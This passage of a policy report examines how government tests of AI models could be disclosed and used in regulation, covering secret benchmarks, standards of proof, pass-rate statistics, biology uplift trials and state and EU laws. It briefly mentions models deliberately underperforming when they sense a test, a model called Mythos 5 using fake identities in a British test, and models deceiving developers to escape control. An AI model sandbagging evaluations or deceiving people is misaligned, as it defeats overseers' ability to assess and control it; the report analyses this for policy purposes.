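Publishing the method but keeping the questions secret offers the most benefit for the least risk. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on data that only NIST provides. The NSA could publish the kinds of task in its benchmark, the rules for scoring, and the score at which a model becomes covered. A critic of the White House framework, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason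 to hide how the program works". Secret questions also make it harder for a developer to hold a model's score just below a published threshold, a risk the NSA might raise, and testers could change the questions regularly.

An agency can also make secret questions easier to trust by publishing a separate digital fingerprint of each one before the test. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. When the agency later retired the questions and released the harmless ones, outsiders could confirm that these were the originals and look for mistakes, though years might have passed.

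Summary results would be most useful for nuclear and biological risks, where even a score by subject might reveal too much. NNSA could rate each model as giving little, some or substantial help with a weapon. An attacker might treat a high rating as a recommendation, so the agency would have reason to delay publishing it until the developer had strengthened the model's safeguards. The agency would also need to publish a rating for every model it tested, because if it published only the low ones, readers would soon guess that a missing rating was high. UK AISI already publishes far more detail on hacking than on biology, which suggests that an agency can disclose different amounts on each subject.

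An agency can also describe what happened in a test, so that others can learn from it, without giving attackers a current list of targets. In August CISA published the results of simulated attacks on two infrastructure organisations, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). One organisation stopped the first intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. AI testers could likewise describe safeguards that worked and ones that failed.

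Developers can share a restricted list, such as NNSA's, with every engineer who needs it. Cleared employees can hear the secret itself but cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may be the only people able to retrain the model. Clearances also generally require US citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers. Companies would therefore need both restricted lists and cleared staff, who would help turn secret findings into instructions that everyone else can read.

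Congress can ask questions that the public cannot, but it has to know what to ask. Hickok pointed out that the June order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. In an August letter, Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking CAISI's reports and removing its documentation on testing agreements. The department does not have to answer a letter from one member, but a law could require regular reports to the relevant committees. Warner's remark about Mythos shows the weakness of relying on briefings alone, since the public heard one sentence and had no document to check it against.

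GAO could do some of the checking for Congress, but it has limited staff. MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* reports that GAO accepted Representative August Pfluger's request to study how extremists use AI, then said the work would have to wait until staff finished other projects. GAO also has long experience of writing public versions of secret findings. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts* describes one, on covert tests of airport screening. The public version disclosed that the Transportation Security Administration's process for dealing with weaknesses had not yet resolved any of those identified, but did not explain how to get a weapon past a scanner.

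Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, are better placed to investigate individual decisions. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency applied its threshold consistently and whether anyone used a borrowed model for spying in breach of the terms. But their independence is limited. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, and one who fears dismissal may avoid investigating a programme that the White House cares about.

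Allies can provide a technical check from outside the American government. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery of the encryption weaknesses was new and valid after US officials briefed it, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958, so British weapons scientists could in principle review NNSA's tests of AI models. But Britain's cybersecurity agency is part of GCHQ, which has the same reasons as the NSA to keep a useful flaw secret. Having American research centres rerun the NSA's tests, as proposed, would provide a similar check at home, but the public and rejected developers would learn no more unless the centres could publish a summary of their findings.

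## How test results could shape regulation

Officials with a worrying test result can respond in at least six ways, from advising the developer in private to writing a rule for the whole industry. No US statute sets a standard of proof for each response. The table lists suggested standards, based on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily officials could undo it.

| Response | Reasonable standard of proof | Cost of a mistake |
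|---|---|---|
| Advice to the developer | One failure that testers can reproduce | A few days of engineers' time |
| Required safeguards | Good reason to suspect a dangerous ability | Blocked requests from innocent users |
| Limited release | A substantial chance of serious danger, and a date for a retest | Lost sales and delayed benefits |
| Refusal of release | Serious danger more likely than not, confirmed by a second team | The loss of a useful product |
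| Withdrawal | As for refusal, but less for the first few days | Customers' work stops without warning |
| A general rule | Consistent results from several models and research groups | Costs for companies that nobody tested, perhaps for years |

Government test results already serve as advice. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that the company drew on American and British government tests when deciding which level of safeguards Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed.

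A simple formula explains why the standard should rise with the cost of the response. Suppose that a dangerous model would do *H* dollars of harm if nobody restricted it, and that restricting a harmless model would waste *C* dollars. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the restriction would prevent all the harm, officials should restrict the model when

p > C / (C + H)

If the harm would be $2 billion and a filter would cost $40 million, a 2% chance of danger justifies the filter. A delay that costs $500 million needs a 20% chance, and a refusal that costs $3 billion needs 60%.

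However, nobody knows *H*. If an official assumes a $1 trillion disaster, the formula justifies the same refusal at a probability of 0.3%, and an official who assumes a large enough disaster could refuse any model. A law should therefore also require specific evidence that the model has a dangerous ability.

A good result could also earn the developer legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer for scrutiny. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The developer would have to prove that it is careful, which is fair when it is asking for a benefit. But if a careless developer were certified, people injured through such misuse would be unable to sue it.

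### Why a score does not settle the risk

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints, which a patient user could supply, showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had not used it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, found that software tools for planning and acting can raise a system's ability above that of the model alone. A model may also deliberately underperform when it picks up signs that it is being tested. A low score therefore cannot rule out an ability, although a high score does show that it exists.

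Knowledge is also different from uplift, because a model can answer expert questions correctly and still be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify how a study was designed or what it measured. A law that banned models with "significant uplift" would have the same problem unless it specified who the users are, what they are trying to do, and what help they would have without the model.

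Safeguards can weaken after they are tested. A developer might loosen a filter because customers complain about blocked requests, or a new jailbreak might defeat it. A safeguard test result should therefore include the version tested and expire after a set time, or sooner if the developer makes a major change.

Officials can sometimes allow a closed model's release while they gather better evidence, because its developer can still tighten the safeguards. They can't do this with an open-weight model, so the case for refusing release on weaker evidence is stronger. But refusing to release an open-weight model also does more harm, because outside researchers lose a model they could have studied and adapted. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk, but noted that this could change with later models.

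### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical biology laboratory, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced the work.

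The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences between the full groups was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

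The trial's result is weak evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did, so the trial had little power to detect a difference between the groups. If the models had truly doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Participants may also have used the models badly, since about 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

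Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested novices on computer-based tasks. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so these users were not getting the most out of them either. The study had only 57 participants, most of whom did a single task, but even the lower end of its 95% range had novices 2.63 times as accurate with models. The two studies are compatible if models help much more with questions on a screen than with laboratory work.

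Uplift results also go out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Wrong advice, as well as a lack of manual skill, had therefore held the novices back, and a repeat of the trial today might find more uplift.

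A co-author of the trial drew policy lessons from it in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, so trials this long cannot be a condition of every release. The post suggested running one about every six months to check whether quicker tests are reliable, and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would take 38% of CAISI's $10 million budget.

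Even a clear uplift result would not give officials a probability of disaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is expert judgement, but it illustrates why a rule should not treat fivefold uplift as fivefold risk.

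### Twelve passes out of twenty

Suppose a law restricts any model that can pass at least 50% of dangerous tasks of a certain kind. Testers give a model 20 such tasks and it passes 12, or 60%. Its true pass rate over all tasks of that kind could still be below 50%.

If a model passes a share *s* of *n* tasks, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

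If a model passes 12 out of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If the regulatory threshold is near the middle of that range, the model could be well below it or well above it.

More tasks would narrow the interval. If the model passed 60 of 100 tasks, the interval would run from 50.2% to 69%, just above the 50% threshold. If it passed 240 of 400, the interval would run from about 55% to 65%. But if a model's true pass rate were 52%, testers would need about 4,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above the threshold, which is impractical when a single task can take an expert many hours. Some models will always be too close to the threshold for testing to settle the question, so lawmakers have to decide whether to treat them as above or below it.

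The table shows how often each of three rules for a 20-task test would wrongly restrict a model with a true rate of 40% and wrongly clear one with a true rate of 60%.

| Rule | Restrict the model if it passes | 40% model wrongly restricted | 60% model wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt counts against release | 6 or more | 87% | 0.2% |
| The score alone decides | 10 or more | 24% | 13% |
| Doubt counts for release | 15 or more | 0.2% | 87% |

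The first rule clears a model only if the whole interval is below 50%, and the last restricts a model only if the whole interval is above it. With 20 tasks, each rule has an 87% error rate for one kind of mistake. With 400 tasks, both rates fall to about 2%. Testers could start with 20 tasks and add more only in doubtful cases, but they would have to fix the procedure in advance, because stopping whenever they liked the result would raise the error rates above those in the table.

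How officials should treat doubt about a test result depends on the restriction they are considering. If it is a cheap filter, doubt should usually count against release, and 12 passes would be enough to require one. The same result would not be enough to refuse release altogether, because doubt should usually count in the developer's favour when the restriction is that severe. The case for counting doubt against release is stronger for an open-weight model, because officials could not correct a mistake later.

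These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. LabBench scores its 20 tasks on more than 400 yes-or-no criteria, at least 20 per task. If all the criteria were independent, GPT-6 Astra's score would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The published margin is about 7, probably because an agent that misunderstands a task fails many of its criteria together. Adding tasks also does not correct for poor testing. If testers never find the prompt that brings out an ability, their result will be wrong even if a thousand tasks make it precise.

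### Where a result could enter state and European law

Three states have passed laws that require large developers to assess catastrophic risks. The laws' main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above the same computing threshold as S. 2938. These laws and the EU AI Act rely mainly on developers' own tests or on outside audits, but a government test result could still matter under each.

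| Law | Who tests or checks | Where a government result could enter |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its safety framework and published summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The same documents, and possibly state regulations |
| Illinois audit law | The developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The same documents, and the auditor's review |
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the European Commission can also test | A Commission evaluation |

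According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each large developer must publish a safety framework, including its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and comply with it. If a developer promised in its framework to withhold any model that CAISI rated above a certain level, breaking that promise would be illegal, so a voluntary federal test would become binding. But the developer could drop the promise first, since it only has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small for such large companies. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which imposes nearly the same duties, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

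In all three states the developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The summary only has to cover assessments made under the developer's framework, so a developer could leave out a bad government result by leaving government tests out of its framework. New York's financial regulator might be able to close that gap, because it has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

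Government test results could be most useful in enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complained that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed that its model could not help with a cyberattack and CAISI had found that it could, the Attorney General would have real evidence. But for weapons, a high score on a knowledge test might not be enough. All three state laws exclude the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so a state might need a comparison with what people can do without the model.

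A test result will rarely count as an incident that a developer must report, because most reportable incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape control in a way that greatly raises the risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The fake identities that Mythos 5 used in the British test probably would not qualify, because the model deceived outsiders rather than its developer and nobody was injured. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

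The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted records, which could include a government report in the developer's files. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether the model is dangerous. The Act also lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits too. A federal programme in which only the government tested models would not qualify.

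The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must evaluate such models, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and could cite a published finding by UK AISI or CAISI as evidence.

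### Using a secret result in a public process

Suppose NNSA finds in a classified test that a new model gives substantial help with a nuclear weapon, and tells the developer the rating but not the reasons. California lets the developer redact its public report for national security, provided it explains the redaction as far as security allows. The developer could truthfully write that a federal agency had assessed nuclear risk and that the result was classified, but this would tell readers almost nothing.

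The developer would risk violating the ban on misleading statements if it wrote that its model posed no nuclear risk. But the state would need evidence from NNSA to prove the statement misleading, and NNSA could refuse to provide it, so enforcement would depend on federal cooperation.

Officials could use a secret result as a reason to run an open test. If the NSA privately found that a model was very good at hacking, CAISI could test the model on harmless systems and publish the findings for states to use. This would work well for hacking but badly for nuclear weapons, where an open test cannot include the secret questions.

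For nuclear risk, NNSA could instead issue an unclassified certificate giving the model version, the date, the rating and whether safeguards were on during the test. A state could then require stronger safeguards, such as a filter, for any model with a high rating. The state and the developer would have to trust the agency, but requiring a filter by mistake would do limited damage.

A certificate would not be enough to justify refusing or withdrawing a model. The developer should be able to challenge the evidence before a judge, through lawyers with security clearances if necessary. Since 1980, American criminal courts have had a procedure to replace secret evidence with unclassified summaries. A closed hearing takes time, so officials might need the power to suspend a model for a few days while they prepare their case.

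Secret results are least suited to justifying a general rule. Courts usually expect an agency to disclose the technical basis for a regulation so that the public can comment on it, although military matters are exempt from the ordinary process. Congress can hear secret evidence before passing a law, but companies and voters would then have to accept the law without seeing that evidence. An agency that wanted to base a general rule on classified tests would have to repeat in public as many of them as it safely could.
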